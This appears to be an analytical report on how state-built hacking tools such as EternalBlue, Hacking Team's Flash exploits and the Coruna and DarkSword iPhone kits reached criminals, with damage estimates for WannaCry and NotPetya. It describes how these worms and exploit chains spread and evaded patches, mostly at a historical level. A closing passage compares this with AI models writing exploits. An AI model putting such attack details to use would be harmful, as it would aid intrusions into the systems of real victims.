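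Criminals in Russia have a particular reason to avoid attention. The Russian state rarely prosecutes hackers, but it arrested members of the DarkSide gang after their ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, caused a diplomatic incident even without a worm. A later gang, BlackMatter, said it avoided certain industries for this reason. The developer of AES-NI offered free decryption to victims in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, presumably to avoid annoying the authorities there. It is hard to spare particular victims with a worm that picks its targets at random, and WannaCry hit computers at Russia's own interior ministry.

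Fear of attention is probably the best single explanation, because it also fits what the gangs did instead. Developers who could write spreading code mostly kept it inside one victim's network, and Retefe's developers limited theirs to a single step. The miners had another reason to avoid attention, since a famous outbreak makes people install updates. But the evidence about motives is thin, because Conficker is only one case and gangs don't usually publish plans they decided against.

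Fear also does much less to deter individual hackers with no business to protect. Such hackers released many worms between 1998 and 2005, in several cases apparently to show off, and the police often caught them. There were surely people like that in 2017, but most had nothing like a gang's programmers, so the difficulty of the remaining work is the more convincing explanation for them. EternalRocks may have been the work of an exception, and its author gave up within a few weeks, once the press had noticed the worm.

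## How much damage followed, and how much of it was due to the leak?

NotPetya probably cost about $10 billion and WannaCry about $1 billion, though either figure could be wrong by a factor of three or more. The leak probably explains nearly all of WannaCry's cost and an uncertain part of NotPetya's. Nobody seems to have added up the damage done by criminals who used the leaked tools.

### Lost, moved and delayed

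After NotPetya reached the Danish shipping company Maersk, its staff reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days. That work was a direct cost and a pure loss, since it only restored what the company already had. The business Maersk lost in the meantime was also a direct cost, but some customers presumably shipped with another line, which earned the money instead. Other sales were only delayed. Beiersdorf, a German consumer-goods company, reported that €35 million of sales had slipped from one quarter into the next.

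Companies that the worm never infected can also lose money, for example when a manufacturer's parts are stuck at a port. These supply-chain losses may exceed the direct ones, but companies don't record them separately in their accounts, so economists have to infer them.

A total therefore depends on which of these losses it includes and whether it subtracts what rivals gained. Many totals are published without a method. For example, Halstead and Righetti report that witnesses and sources at a single US House hearing put the cost of SoBig, a 2003 email worm, at anywhere from $500 million to $30 billion. One website puts the damage from Melissa, a 1999 worm, at more than $1 billion, while the plea agreement of the worm's author puts it at more than $80 million.

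Many of the largest early damage estimates came from mi2g, a security company that kept its model secret and, according to critics, gained publicity from high numbers. Its data imply that yearly damage from major attacks grew 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while a survey of hundreds of American IT professionals found a 1.6-fold increase over the same period. Halstead and Righetti calculate that if the survey's growth figure is right, major attacks cost about $4 billion in 2003, not the $120 billion that mi2g's data imply.

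High figures also persist because people copy them. Tom Johansmeyer, who compiled the most-used list of cyber disasters, takes the higher estimate when his sources disagree, to show that cyber risk is smaller than people fear even on the high figures. That suits his argument, but anyone who treats his numbers as best guesses will overstate the damage.

### NotPetya

The best-known figure, at least $10 billion, comes from Tom Bossert, the White House's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack. There is no public calculation behind it.

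Halstead and Righetti found only one academic estimate with an explanation of its method. It comes from *Pirates without Borders* (2020), by the Federal Reserve economists Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva. They searched American regulatory filings and checked some 4,500 newspaper articles by hand for companies that NotPetya had hit. They found eight listed companies that had disclosed their costs and whose customers they could trace.

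| Company | Reported cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million | Could not fill orders for some products, including vaccines |
| FedEx | $400 million | European subsidiary still working partly by hand six weeks later |
| Maersk | $300 million | Handled most cargo manually, with volume down about 20 per cent |
| Mondelez | $180 million | Spent $84 million of this on investigating and restoring its networks |
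| Reckitt Benckiser | $117 million | Lost about 1 per cent of annual sales |
| Nuance | $92 million | Dictation service for hospitals went down |
| Beiersdorf | $43 million | Offices cut off from email for days |
| WPP | $15 million | Got off lightly because its systems were not fully connected |

These add up to $1.8 billion. For the supply chain, Crosignani and colleagues identified 233 customers of the eight companies and compared their profits before and after the attack with those of similar companies that had no link to the eight. They give the example of two imaginary American makers of medical equipment, neither of them infected by the worm. One ships with Maersk and the other with Evergreen, a shipping line with no subsidiary in Ukraine, where the worm started. If the first maker's profits then fall relative to the second's, the most likely reason is that the worm infected Maersk.

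The customers' yearly operating profit fell by 1.3 percentage points of their total assets, about a quarter of what a typical company in the sample earned. The fall was 2.9 points for customers with four or fewer suppliers in the stricken company's industry, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. There was no clear effect on the eight companies' own suppliers or on their customers' customers. The economists put the total loss to customers at $7.3 billion. *Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023), the journal version, reports the same ratio of about four dollars lost by customers for every dollar lost directly.

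The $7.3 billion estimate is less reliable than the regression behind it. According to a footnote, it combines the 1.3-point result with the number of customers, their average assets and their average profits. On the paper's averages, the customers together held about $9.1 trillion in assets and earned about $560 billion a year, and 1.3 per cent of those profits is $7.3 billion. But in the regression, profits fell by an amount equal to 1.3 per cent of assets, which would be about $118 billion a year.

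Both estimates are doubtful. The larger one is hard to believe given that the direct victims lost $1.8 billion. It is also right only if giant companies suffered in proportion to small ones, and the regression gives every company equal weight. The smaller one seems to treat percentage points of assets as a percentage of profits. Crosignani and colleagues call it conservative, and it may well be, but its agreement with the White House figure supports both numbers less than it appears to.

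The $9.1 billion total may be too high for better-known reasons. If a Maersk customer loses an order to a competitor in the comparison group, the gap between the two counts the order twice, even though the economy has lost little. The direct costs also include sales that went to rivals. Some customers certainly switched suppliers, because within six months the affected customers had taken on 13 to 15 per cent more new suppliers in the stricken industries than comparable companies had. They also kept up their investment and employment by running down cash and drawing on bank credit, so the loss didn't spread much beyond profits.

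Other omissions make the total too low. It excludes companies in Ukraine and Russia, governments, hospitals and private firms, though about three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti add Ukraine, adjust for its lower incomes, convert to today's dollars and get about $17 billion. They can't tell how far the errors cancel out, and settle on damage on the order of $10 billion.

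Their second method starts from a claim by Ukraine's finance minister that NotPetya cost the country 0.5 per cent of its GDP, or about $560 million. Spread over 500,000 infections, that is about $1,100 each. They scale this up for richer countries, so that a German infection counts 17 times as much as a Ukrainian one, and reach $2.6 billion worldwide, which gives the low end of their range of $3 billion to $10 billion. The low end deserves less weight because the 500,000 comes from an anonymous expert who generalised from the cases he had worked on, and because the head of Ukraine's cyber police, interviewed for the same article as the minister, called such calculations "rather arbitrary".

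Dollar totals also don't show who suffered most. According to a Ukrainian official, the worm knocked out a tenth of the country's computers in a day, and about half of those were beyond repair. Ukraine still makes up little of any of these totals because its people were poor, even though losing a dollar hurts a poor person more.

### WannaCry

The press reports two totals for the damage from WannaCry, $4 billion and $8 billion. Both go back to Cyence, a cyber-insurance company, but Halstead and Righetti could not find the original estimate or the calculation behind either figure.

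They therefore made their own estimate. By their preferred figures, NotPetya cost about $17,000 per infected machine. WannaCry infected about 230,000 machines, so at the same cost per machine it would have cost about $4 billion. They treat this as an upper limit because NotPetya made the whole machine unusable, while WannaCry mainly attacked data files, which some victims recovered.

The other approach starts with England's National Health Service (NHS), one of the most prominent victims. A 2017 investigation by the National Audit Office, which examines public spending for the UK Parliament, found that WannaCry had disrupted at least a third of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. The NHS identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at more than 19,000. In five areas, patients had to travel further for emergency care. No NHS organisation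 paid the ransom, and the Department of Health didn't know how much the disruption had cost. The auditors reported that every infected organisation could have protected itself with fairly simple measures, such as installing the patch.

An academic study of hospitals and other specialist care later estimated the cost to the NHS at £5.9 million, while the Department of Health estimated £92 million. Halstead and Righetti note that these are roughly 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the NHS's budget, and that if WannaCry had cost the world economy the same shares, the totals would be $4.4 billion and $68 billion. That assumes the NHS was a typical victim, which is very unlikely, since it became famous for being hit so badly. After further adjustments that they call highly subjective, their best guess is about $1 billion, with a range of $1 billion to $4 billion.

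The low end seems more likely, because the high end assumes that WannaCry did as much harm per machine as NotPetya. Even at $1 billion, WannaCry cost its victims thousands of dollars for every dollar of ransom that reached its bitcoin addresses. It would still be among the costliest cyberattacks with a credible estimate. The most expensive other incident in a 2020 review by the US government's cybersecurity agency was the theft of federal personnel records, at $760 million.

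### Could it have been a hundred times worse?

Halstead and Righetti argue that modest changes to the code could have raised the damage from either worm to the order of $100 billion. WannaCry had a kill switch that checked for a certain web address, and new encryption stopped once a researcher registered that address, seven hours into the outbreak. NotPetya spread only within the networks it had entered, while WannaCry also attacked random addresses across the internet. Omitting the kill switch or letting NotPetya attack the wider internet would have taken little work.

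They try three extrapolations of their own and add a set of scenarios that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published in 2019.

| Method | Main assumption | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry keeps spreading | Infections double every 1.2 hours, with no kill switch and no machine patched | $6 billion after 2 more hours, $3.9 trillion after 13 |
| Ukraine's loss of GDP, worldwide | Every country loses 0.5 per cent | $408 billion |
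| Ukraine's loss of computers, worldwide | 5 per cent of 2 billion computers, at $500 each | $50 billion |
| Lloyd's scenarios | Ransomware spreads by email to between 250,000 and 613,000 companies | $85 billion to $193 billion |

For the third method, Halstead and Righetti print $25 billion, but their own inputs multiply to $50 billion.

The first method produces the most extreme estimates, and they don't believe the top of its range. Real outbreaks slow down as the worm runs out of new machines to infect and people disconnect computers. Damage also stops growing in proportion to infections, because a company that has lost a tenth of its computers may have to close anyway, so losing the rest costs it much less. The method also assumes that no machine had the patch, which no change to WannaCry's code could have made true. The worm would have had to be released before the patch came out on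 14 March, a month before the leak.

The second and third methods apply unverified claims by Ukrainian officials to the whole world. The Lloyd's scenarios don't quite fit WannaCry either. Their imaginary malware needs somebody to open an email, which WannaCry did not, but even in the mildest scenario it works on 43 per cent of the world's devices, about twice WannaCry's share. Lloyd's also doesn't fully explain how it estimated the length of the shutdowns or the knock-on losses. The $100 billion figure therefore rests mainly on one insurer's scenarios and a good deal of judgement.

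The evidence for tens of billions of dollars is better. Kryptos Logic, a security company, says the kill switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. Lloyd's scenarios imply a cost of about $2,600 per infected computer. If each prevented infection had been on a separate machine, the extra damage would have been about $40 billion. Some were repeat infections of the same machine, which lowers that figure, but Kryptos Logic also thought the worm might have reached tens of millions of computers without the kill switch. All these estimates apply to the computers of 2017.

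### Without the leak

"Without the leak" can mean that nobody stole the tools, or that the Shadow Brokers stole them but never published them. In the first case, the NSA would have had no theft to warn Microsoft about, and the flaw might have stayed open for years while the agency went on using it. In the second, Microsoft would presumably have released the March patch anyway, and only the thieves and anyone they shared the exploits with would have had them. The second case is easier to reason about because it changes only the publication.

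Without the leak, WannaCry would probably have been a minor piece of ransomware. North Korean programmers were working on early versions at least three months before the outbreak, about two months before the leak, but none of those versions caused a comparable outbreak. They could have tried to write an exploit themselves, using Microsoft's patch to help find the flaw. Halstead and Righetti think there is about a one-in-three chance that a state on North Korea's level could develop an elite exploit within a year. The median expert in their survey put the chance at 27 per cent, and the median forecaster put it at 70 per cent.

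Even if North Korea could have built such an exploit itself, it might not have used it in a worm. A worm exposes its exploit to security companies worldwide, so a state with its own exploit would have good reason to save it for spying. The leaked exploits were already public, so North Korea lost nothing by using them. Allowing for some chance that it would have launched a similar worm without them, the leak probably accounts for 80 to 100 per cent of WannaCry's damage.

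It is much harder to say how much of NotPetya's damage was due to the leak. Russian hackers got in without the leaked exploits, by compromising M.E.Doc, accounting software that about 80 per cent of Ukrainian firms used. NotPetya used the NSA's exploits to spread, but it also carried Mimikatz, a freely available tool that pulls passwords out of a computer's memory. With the password of an account that had sufficient privileges, it could take over even machines patched against the exploits. Russia had been attacking Ukraine's computers for years, including those that ran its power grid, so it would probably have launched something like NotPetya without the leak.

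The exploits mattered where the first infected machine held no useful password, because NotPetya could then break into an unpatched neighbour and look for passwords there. Crosignani and colleagues attribute the worm's easy spread to EternalBlue, but add that the worm could take passwords from an unpatched computer and use them on patched ones. That suggests the two methods together spread the worm further than either would have alone. There seems to be no public count of how many machines each method infected.

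Russia also may not have needed the Shadow Brokers to publish anything. Halstead and Righetti write that it released NotPetya two to four months after getting access to the NSA's tools. The Shadow Brokers published them only two and a half months before the attack, so any longer interval would mean that Russia had them before publication. Russia could almost certainly have built its own exploits as well, though it too might have preferred to keep those for spying.

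The leak's share of the damage could be as low as 20 per cent if NotPetya would have spread through most of the big corporate networks, where the expensive losses were, using stolen passwords alone. It could be 70 per cent if the worm would usually have stopped at the first machine or two without the leaked tools. The true figure could lie outside that range, but these limits seem reasonable on the public evidence.

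| | Damage | Share due to publication of the tools | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | About $1 billion | 80–100 per cent | $0.8–1 billion |
| NotPetya | About $10 billion | 20–70 per cent | $2–7 billion |
| Both | About $11 billion | 25–75 per cent | $3–8 billion |

WannaCry depended more on the leak than NotPetya did, but it caused less of the damage. This result depends heavily on the damage estimates used. If WannaCry cost $4 billion and NotPetya only $3 billion, the leak could account for nearly nine-tenths of their combined damage.

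Some historical evidence suggests that a large share of the damage was due to the leak. In Johansmeyer's list, WannaCry and NotPetya are the only major worms since 2009, and both came within 11 weeks of the leak. Halstead and Righetti take this as evidence that a shortage of elite exploits had been holding such attacks back. But these are only two events, and NotPetya was part of a conflict that was already under way.

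Missing patches were also a cause, and the shares of the damage due to each cause needn't add up to 100 per cent. WannaCry could break into a machine only if the exploit had been published and the owner had not installed the patch (or, on old versions of Windows, could not get one). Installing the patch everywhere would have prevented nearly all of WannaCry and some of NotPetya. Crosignani and colleagues mention that many firms reportedly put off updates for fear of breaking their other software, so some machines were left unpatched deliberately.

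### The criminals' share

The known criminal takings from the leaked exploits are tiny next to these sums. Smominru, the largest of the mining operations, had earned at most $3.6 million by early 2018. But criminals' income is a poor measure of what their victims lost. Lloyd's allowed $350 to clean up one infected device. If the owners of all 526,000 machines in Smominru's network had spent that much on each, the total would have been about $184 million, some fifty times what the miners made. Many owners probably never noticed the infection, though, and had only a slower computer and a larger electricity bill.

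At $350 a device, criminals mining cryptocurrency would have had to infect more than 30 million machines to match the $11 billion in damage from the two state worms. The counts of vulnerable and infected computers are all far below that, so mining, at least, can't have cost as much as the worms did.

A single company hit by ransomware or a banking trojan can lose millions, but there is no public total for what Uiwix, Satan and TrickBot cost the organisations whose networks they entered through EternalBlue. Even a good total would include thefts that the same gangs would have committed with emails and stolen passwords, just as NotPetya's total includes damage it would have done without the NSA's exploits. The worms' damage is better documented because it happened within days and hit well-known companies that had to explain their losses to shareholders, while the criminals' damage was spread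 over years and thousands of smaller organisations that had no such duty.

Based on public information, the two state worms probably did more damage than all criminal use of the leaked tools combined. Unreported ransomware losses could narrow the gap, but it isn't possible to say by how much, because few victims publish how the intruders got from the first computer to the others.

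## By what other routes has state-grade capability reached criminals?

The Shadow Brokers published NSA tools on the open internet. Tools built by states and the companies that supply them have also leaked more quietly. The target of an attack can copy the tool used against it, an employee can sell a tool, and a customer who bought one legally can pass it on. In several known cases, the only identified recipients are another state's hackers, so those cases show how tools leak but not what criminals do with them.

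### Leaks to the public

Hacking Team was a company in Milan that sold surveillance software to police forces and intelligence agencies. On 5 July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of its emails, invoices and source code. The files included a working exploit for a flaw, unknown to Adobe, in Adobe Flash, the program that then played video and animation in most web browsers. By 7 July criminals had added the exploit to at least three exploit kits, which are programs that criminals rent out to infect people who visit a booby-trapped web page. Adobe released a patch the next day. Within a week researchers had found two more previously unknown Flash flaws in the files, and criminals were also using one of those before Adobe patched it.

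That was faster than any known criminal use of EternalBlue, where the earliest likely case came ten days after the leak. Kit operators were probably faster because they already had malicious pages, payloads and paying customers, and only had to swap one exploit for another. The people behind Adylkuzz had to set up their own servers to scan for targets.

On 7 March 2017, five weeks before the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue, WikiLeaks began publishing a collection of CIA hacking files that it called Vault 7. The first batch contained nearly 9,000 documents, but WikiLeaks held back the code of working cyber weapons, so the release mostly described hacking methods. Even so, Cisco's engineers used the documents to find a flaw in more than 300 of the company's network switch models, and Cisco announced it within ten days. A researcher published an exploit for the flaw in April, before Cisco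 had a patch.

WikiLeaks later released some source code, including that of Hive, the CIA's system for controlling malware it had already planted. In 2022 researchers at the Chinese company Qihoo 360 found an altered version of Hive in use, but it isn't known who was running it. No criminal outbreak has been traced to Vault 7, most likely because the exploits were missing. A shortage of interested criminals can't explain the lack of outbreaks, since the documents appeared in the same spring as the NSA's tools.

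### Copied from an attack

A state that uses an exploit gives its target a chance to study it. In 2019 Symantec, an American security company, reported that the Chinese-linked group Buckeye had been using a version of the NSA's DoublePulsar backdoor since March 2016, 13 months before the Shadow Brokers published it. Buckeye installed the backdoor with its own program, which exploited two Windows zero-days. Two of the NSA's leaked exploits also used one of these zero-days. Symantec thought Buckeye had most likely rebuilt the tools from traces that an NSA attack left in network traffic. It thought it less likely that Buckeye had broken into a badly secured NSA server or had help from an insider.

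Check Point described a similar case in 2021. APT31, another Chinese-linked group, had cloned an NSA exploit that gives an intruder higher privileges on a Windows machine they have already entered. The original dates from 2013 and the clone, which Check Point named Jian, from 2014. APT31 used Jian from 2015 or earlier until Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017. The American defence company Lockheed Martin had reported the flaw to Microsoft, which suggests that someone had used Jian against an American target.

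Neither exploit is known to have reached criminals by this route. Copying a tool from its traces takes skill, and the NSA had little reason to attack criminal gangs, so few gangs would have had anything to copy.

Criminals did benefit from Stuxnet once researchers had copied one of its exploits. Stuxnet spread partly through a flaw in the way Windows displays shortcut icons. Analysts made the flaw public in mid-July 2010, and ordinary criminal malware was using it within about a week. Microsoft patched it on 2 August. In the eight months to June 2014, Kaspersky's software still detected exploits for the flaw more than 50 million times, on some 19 million computers.

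Symantec found that in November 2008, well before the public knew of Stuxnet, a criminal trojan called Zlob had used a flaw that Stuxnet also used. Zlob's developers may have found the flaw themselves or bought it from somebody who had. So a criminal who uses the same vulnerability as a state may not have the state's exploit, and a claim of a leak requires matching code.

### Sold by an insider

Starting in 2022, Peter Williams sold eight zero-day exploits for millions of dollars to Operation Zero, a Russian company that buys and resells exploits. Williams is the former general manager of Trenchant, the division of the American defence company L3Harris that makes hacking tools. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Trenchant sells its tools only to the United States and its close allies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom). Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025, and an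 American court sentenced him in February 2026 to a little over seven years in prison.

The Shadow Brokers had failed to sell better-known hacking tools for less money, probably because buyers distrusted an anonymous seller. Williams dealt repeatedly with one established broker under written contracts that included later payments for support, so each side had a reason to keep its word. If his case is typical, insider sales may move exploits far more efficiently than public auctions, and they leave much less for outsiders to notice.

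Prosecutors argued that buyers could have used the eight exploits for anything from fraud and ransomware to military operations. But no public document links any of the exploits to a particular victim, and Operation Zero has described its customers as Russian companies and government bodies, so it isn't clear that any criminal received one.

### Resold: the Coruna kit

The fullest account of a state-grade tool ending up with thieves is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna*, published on 3 March 2026. Coruna is a kit for breaking into iPhones that contains 23 exploits, arranged into five complete chains. Each chain starts with a flaw in the phone's web browser and uses further exploits to take control of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Together, the chains cover versions from iOS 13 (September 2019) to iOS 17.2.1 (December 2023).

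The phone's owner only has to open a web page that carries the Coruna kit. Hidden code on the page checks that the phone is real, identifies its model and software version, and loads the exploits that fit. Coruna is still not an elite exploit in Halstead and Righetti's sense, because somebody must visit the page, and Google doesn't describe any way for it to spread from phone to phone.

Google saw three users of one iPhone exploit chain in a single year. In February 2025 it captured parts of the chain, which a customer of a surveillance company was using in highly targeted operations. Google names neither the customer nor the company. That summer the same code appeared on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including online shops and sellers of industrial equipment. A suspected Russian espionage group that Google calls UNC6353 sent it only to selected iPhone users in one area.

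At the end of the year Google found the kit on a very large number of fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance, including one that posed as a cryptocurrency exchange. Pop-ups urged visitors to come back on an iPhone. The attackers this time were UNC6691, a group working from China for money, and they infected vulnerable iPhones regardless of location. Google learned that the kit was called Coruna because the group had carelessly installed the developers' debug version on one site, which left the exploits' internal names readable.

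The thieves seem to have supplied the payload themselves. Google says that it lacks the usual functions of a surveillance company's product. It searches the phone's notes for phrases such as "backup phrase" and "bank account", reads QR codes in saved pictures, and can load add-ons aimed at 18 cryptocurrency and wallet apps. Its log messages are in Chinese, while the comments in the exploits are in native English. Some of the Chinese text looks as if a language model wrote it. Of the items on the Atlantic Council's list, the group obtained the exploits ready-made and added its own payload, control servers and operators. That is easier than building an iPhone exploit chain, and apparently within reach of a criminal group.

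Apple had patched the newest of the kit's browser flaws on 22 January 2024, about a year before Google first saw the kit and nearly two years before the thieves used it. The other exploits need a browser flaw to get in, so any iPhone updated since that date was safe from the kit. The thieves were using former zero-days against people who had not updated, though CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack* (2026) quotes Patrick Wardle, a specialist in Apple security, as saying that even lowly cybercriminals were now using zero-days against Apple devices.

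Some of those people had little reason to hurry. According to The Hacker News, Apple fixed another of the browser flaws in July 2023 but didn't list it in its security notes until November 2025. After Google's report, the US government's cybersecurity agency told federal agencies to fix three of Coruna's flaws by 26 March 2026.

The exploits probably reached thieves because they were old. A spy wants to get into a particular person's phone and has little use for an exploit that fails if the phone is updated, while a thief can target anyone who hasn't updated. An old exploit may therefore still be valuable to a criminal after it has lost most of its value to an intelligence service, and its owner has less to lose by parting with it. Google describes a market in "second hand" zero-days, though it infers this market from the kit's movements and has not seen a sale.

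There is no public figure for how much the thieves took. iVerify (2026), an American company that sells phone-security software, says they worked mostly through pornography and cryptocurrency sites, and calls this the first observed mass attack on phones by criminals using tools a state had probably built. Its chief product officer told CyberScoop that the attack had affected at least 42,000 devices. In the same article, iVerify's co-founder, Rocky Cole, called it a potential "EternalBlue moment". WannaCry infected more than five times as many machines, in days and without anybody visiting a web page. But North Korea released WannaCry, while criminals carried out the Coruna attack, so Coruna is more direct evidence of a state-grade tool in criminal hands.

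### Who built Coruna?

Google doesn't say who built the kit and says it is unclear how it changed hands. It notes that two of the exploits target vulnerabilities that were also used as zero-days in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that Kaspersky discovered on its own employees' iPhones in 2023. The Russian government blamed that campaign on the NSA, which declined to comment.

A shared vulnerability is weak evidence that code was copied, as Zlob shows. Kaspersky at first told The Hacker News that working code for both flaws was public and that it had no evidence of copying. After collecting the whole kit and comparing the code, it concluded in *Coruna* (2026) that one of the five kernel exploits is an updated version of the one used in Triangulation, and that all five share an underlying framework.

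The older exploit attacks a flaw that Apple had closed by iOS 16.5, yet its code checks for iOS 17.2 and for processors that Apple released in autumn 2023, where it could never work. The developers probably kept a shared codebase, updated it for newer exploits, and rebuilt the older one along with the rest. Somebody who had only copied the Triangulation exploit would have had no reason to do that. Kaspersky (2026) said separately that it was confident the same author wrote the kernel exploits in both. Kaspersky is a Russian company and was a victim of Triangulation, but its argument rests on code that other researchers can check, and it doesn't name a country.

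iVerify does name one, with varying confidence. Its press release of 3 March claims "some evidence" that Coruna is a leaked US government framework. iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026), which bears the same date, states flatly that the United States built it and that somebody later leaked or stole it and resold it. Cole's published reasons are the quality of the code, the native English, and comments that reminded him of insider jokes in the American defence industry. He has worked around that industry, so his impression counts for something, but native speakers of English also work for other governments and for private companies.

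The Hacker News cites a TechCrunch report in which two former L3Harris employees said that Trenchant had probably designed the kit. Costin Raiu, a security researcher, pointed out that many of the exploits are named after birds, as Trenchant's are. The former employees' account is stronger evidence than the names, though they are anonymous. TechCrunch also suggested that Operation Zero might have acquired Coruna and sold it on, which would connect the kit to Williams.

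The connection is possible but has gaps. Williams sold eight exploits, while Coruna has 23 and a framework around them. The involvement of a Russian broker also makes it easier to explain how a Russian espionage group got the kit than how thieves in China did. It is unclear, too, when the kit leaked. If Trenchant was the developer, the surveillance company that Google declined to name could be Trenchant itself, and the customer of February 2025 could be an allied government using what it had bought. The kit would then have reached Russian hackers within about five months of that date and thieves within ten. But a government with access to Trenchant's current products would have had little need for a browser exploit that Apple had patched a year before, so that customer may already have been buying second-hand.

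There is good evidence that the tool and Triangulation share authorship. American origin is likely but unproven, and the evidence for Trenchant's role is mainly two people's word. The most important gap in explaining the tool's spread is how it passed from one holder to the next. Google left this open, and nobody has published evidence that the tool was sold, stolen or given away at any step.

### DarkSword

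Two weeks after the Coruna report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) described a second iPhone tool that had passed through several hands. DarkSword is a single chain of six vulnerabilities that works on iOS 18.4 to 18.7. iVerify (2026) found it through a suspicious address on servers that the Russian group had used for Coruna.

Google had seen DarkSword used since November 2025 in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. One user lured Saudis with a fake Snapchat site. Google linked the campaigns in Turkey and Malaysia to PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company, and its customers. UNC6353 was again the group in Ukraine. None of the users Google identified was an ordinary criminal group. Three of the six vulnerabilities were zero-days when attackers used them, so DarkSword, unlike Coruna, was still new when it began to circulate. Google reported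 the flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple had patched all of them by iOS 26.3, before the report came out.

Small errors in the code show that some of DarkSword's users, who were espionage groups and a commercial vendor, understood little about it. The group behind the Snapchat site ran a loader that fetched the same exploit whatever version of iOS it detected, which defeated the purpose of having several exploits. A Russian-language comment in UNC6353's version suggests that the group didn't know whether one step was still necessary and left it in to be safe. Google thinks that each user adapted a common base supplied by DarkSword's developers.

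Cole saw the same carelessness as a sign of how cheap such tools had become. He said in Claims Journal's *Researchers Uncover iPhone Spyware Capable of Penetrating Millions of Devices* (2026) that the attackers evidently didn't mind if security companies discovered the exploits and made them useless. The article cites an estimate by iVerify and the security company Lookout that 220 to 270 million iPhones were still running vulnerable versions of iOS. There is no comparable figure for how many were infected.

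According to Schneier's *Entries Tagged "iOS"* (2026), a version of DarkSword then leaked onto the internet a week after researchers had identified it, and by early May people were using it more broadly. Coruna could have spread in a similar way without a leaker, because some of the links listed in Google's report still worked when it came out. Kaspersky used them to get the entire kit, and anyone else who followed them in time could have done the same. Kaspersky's *The iPhone* (2026) describes both tools as now in use for mass infections of ordinary people.

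The two kits were still turning up in October, when *DarkSword/Coruna Open Directory Finding Report* (Lake, 2026), written for the internet-mapping company Censys, described a publicly readable server folder linked to both. According to AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026), a security report found in November that criminal attacks now made up most of its detections of sophisticated iPhone spyware. Antipov (2026), in *Шпионское ПО для iPhone больше не для шпионов* ("iPhone spyware is no longer for spies"), puts the share at three-quarters.

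That share shows that criminal use is no longer rare, but it doesn't mean that most people who hold such tools are criminals. Thieves infect as many phones as they can, while spies infect only a few, so one criminal campaign can outnumber all the espionage in the sample. Spies also take more trouble to avoid detection.

### How long each route took

The table gives the time between each tool's escape and its first known use by the recipient, and compares the date of that use with the date of the patch. EternalBlue is included for comparison.

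| Case | How it got out | First known users afterwards | Time after the escape | Relative to the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet's shortcut flaw, 2010 | Analysts publicised the attack | Criminals | About a week | More than a week before |
| Jian, by 2015 | Copied, probably from an attack | Chinese-linked spies | Unknown | About two years before |
| Hacking Team's first Flash exploit, 2015 | Public leak | Criminals | 2 days | 1 day before |
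| Buckeye's DoublePulsar, 2016 | Copied, probably from an attack | Chinese-linked spies | Unknown | A year before |
| EternalBlue, 2017 | Public leak | Criminals | 10 to 18 days | 41 to 49 days after |
| Hive, from the CIA files, 2017 | Public leak | Unknown | About 5 years | Not an exploit |
| Trenchant's exploits, 2022–2025 | Insider sale | Unknown, through a Russian broker | Unknown | Unknown |
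| Coruna, 2025 | Unknown, probably resale | Suspected Russian spies, then thieves | Thieves: 10 months after the first sighting | Thieves: about 23 months after |
| DarkSword, 2025–2026 | Shared or sold, then public leak | Spies, then wider use | Wider use: within 6 weeks of the leak | Wider use: after all six patches |

Criminals began exploiting a flaw within days or weeks whenever a working exploit, or enough detail to write one, became public. For the Stuxnet flaw and Hacking Team's first exploit, publication also alerted the software's maker, which released a patch within three weeks. Microsoft had patched the flaw behind EternalBlue a month before that exploit leaked. Exploits seem to have reached criminals much more slowly through resale, though Coruna is the only case with dates. Its delay may also be shorter than it looks, because the kit may not have escaped when it was first seen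 in February 2025, and the thieves may have had it for months before Google noticed.

Coruna could still do harm after a long delay. ESET's counts of attempted EternalBlue attacks were still approaching their peak 23 months after the patch. A tool that arrives two years late may be nearly as useful as a new one to criminals who can make a living by attacking people who never update.

### The cases nobody has found

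Outsiders took a long time to notice these cases. Symantec published its finding about Buckeye three years after the first use it identified, and Check Point's report on Jian came about six years after that exploit's first known use. If such delays are normal, there are probably transfers from the past few years that outsiders have not yet noticed.

Users who attack many targets are also much easier to find than those who attack few. Google recovered the complete Coruna kit only after thieves had spread it over a great many websites and left a debug version on one of them. If the second buyer had been the last, the public would know of some exploits on Ukrainian websites and little else. The record therefore likely underrepresents transfers between states, or to a gang that picked its victims carefully. If so, escapes are more frequent than the record suggests, but each missing case probably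 did less damage than the known ones.

Leaks that led to little are also missing, but because few people write about them. Vault 7 is remembered because it embarrassed the CIA. Most of the exploits in the Shadow Brokers' release never became famous. EsteemAudit worked on old versions of Windows for which Microsoft released no patch until June 2017, two months after the leak, yet nobody used it to cause an outbreak. Anyone who judged leaked exploits by EternalBlue alone would greatly overestimate the damage a typical one does.

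The record also depends on who the researchers are and what they sell. Most of the tools in the table are American, or probably so. American agencies and their contractors may lose more tools, or build more worth stealing. But a Russian or Chinese exploit that reached a local gang might also never come to the attention of a company that publishes in English. Security companies also sell protection against the attacks they describe. When iVerify announced Coruna, it promoted its own product and complained that Apple gives outside companies too little access to the iPhone.

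Above all, nobody can calculate what fraction of exploits escapes in a year, because neither states nor companies such as Trenchant publish how many they hold. If they hold thousands, the handful of known cases would mean that they keep nearly all of them secret. But the 23 exploits in Coruna alone would be a sizeable share if only a few hundred of this quality exist in the world.

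## Does AI capability spread the way the leaked exploits did?

AI capability spreads partly the way the leaked exploits did. Anyone can copy a published AI model as easily as EternalBlue, and nobody can take it back. But patches make an exploit less useful over time, whereas a model that writes exploits can be used to attack new flaws. How much that matters depends on how good a model criminals can get. The best models can now write serious exploits, but their developers restrict their use. In the summer of 2026, the models that anyone can download were still much worse at writing exploits.

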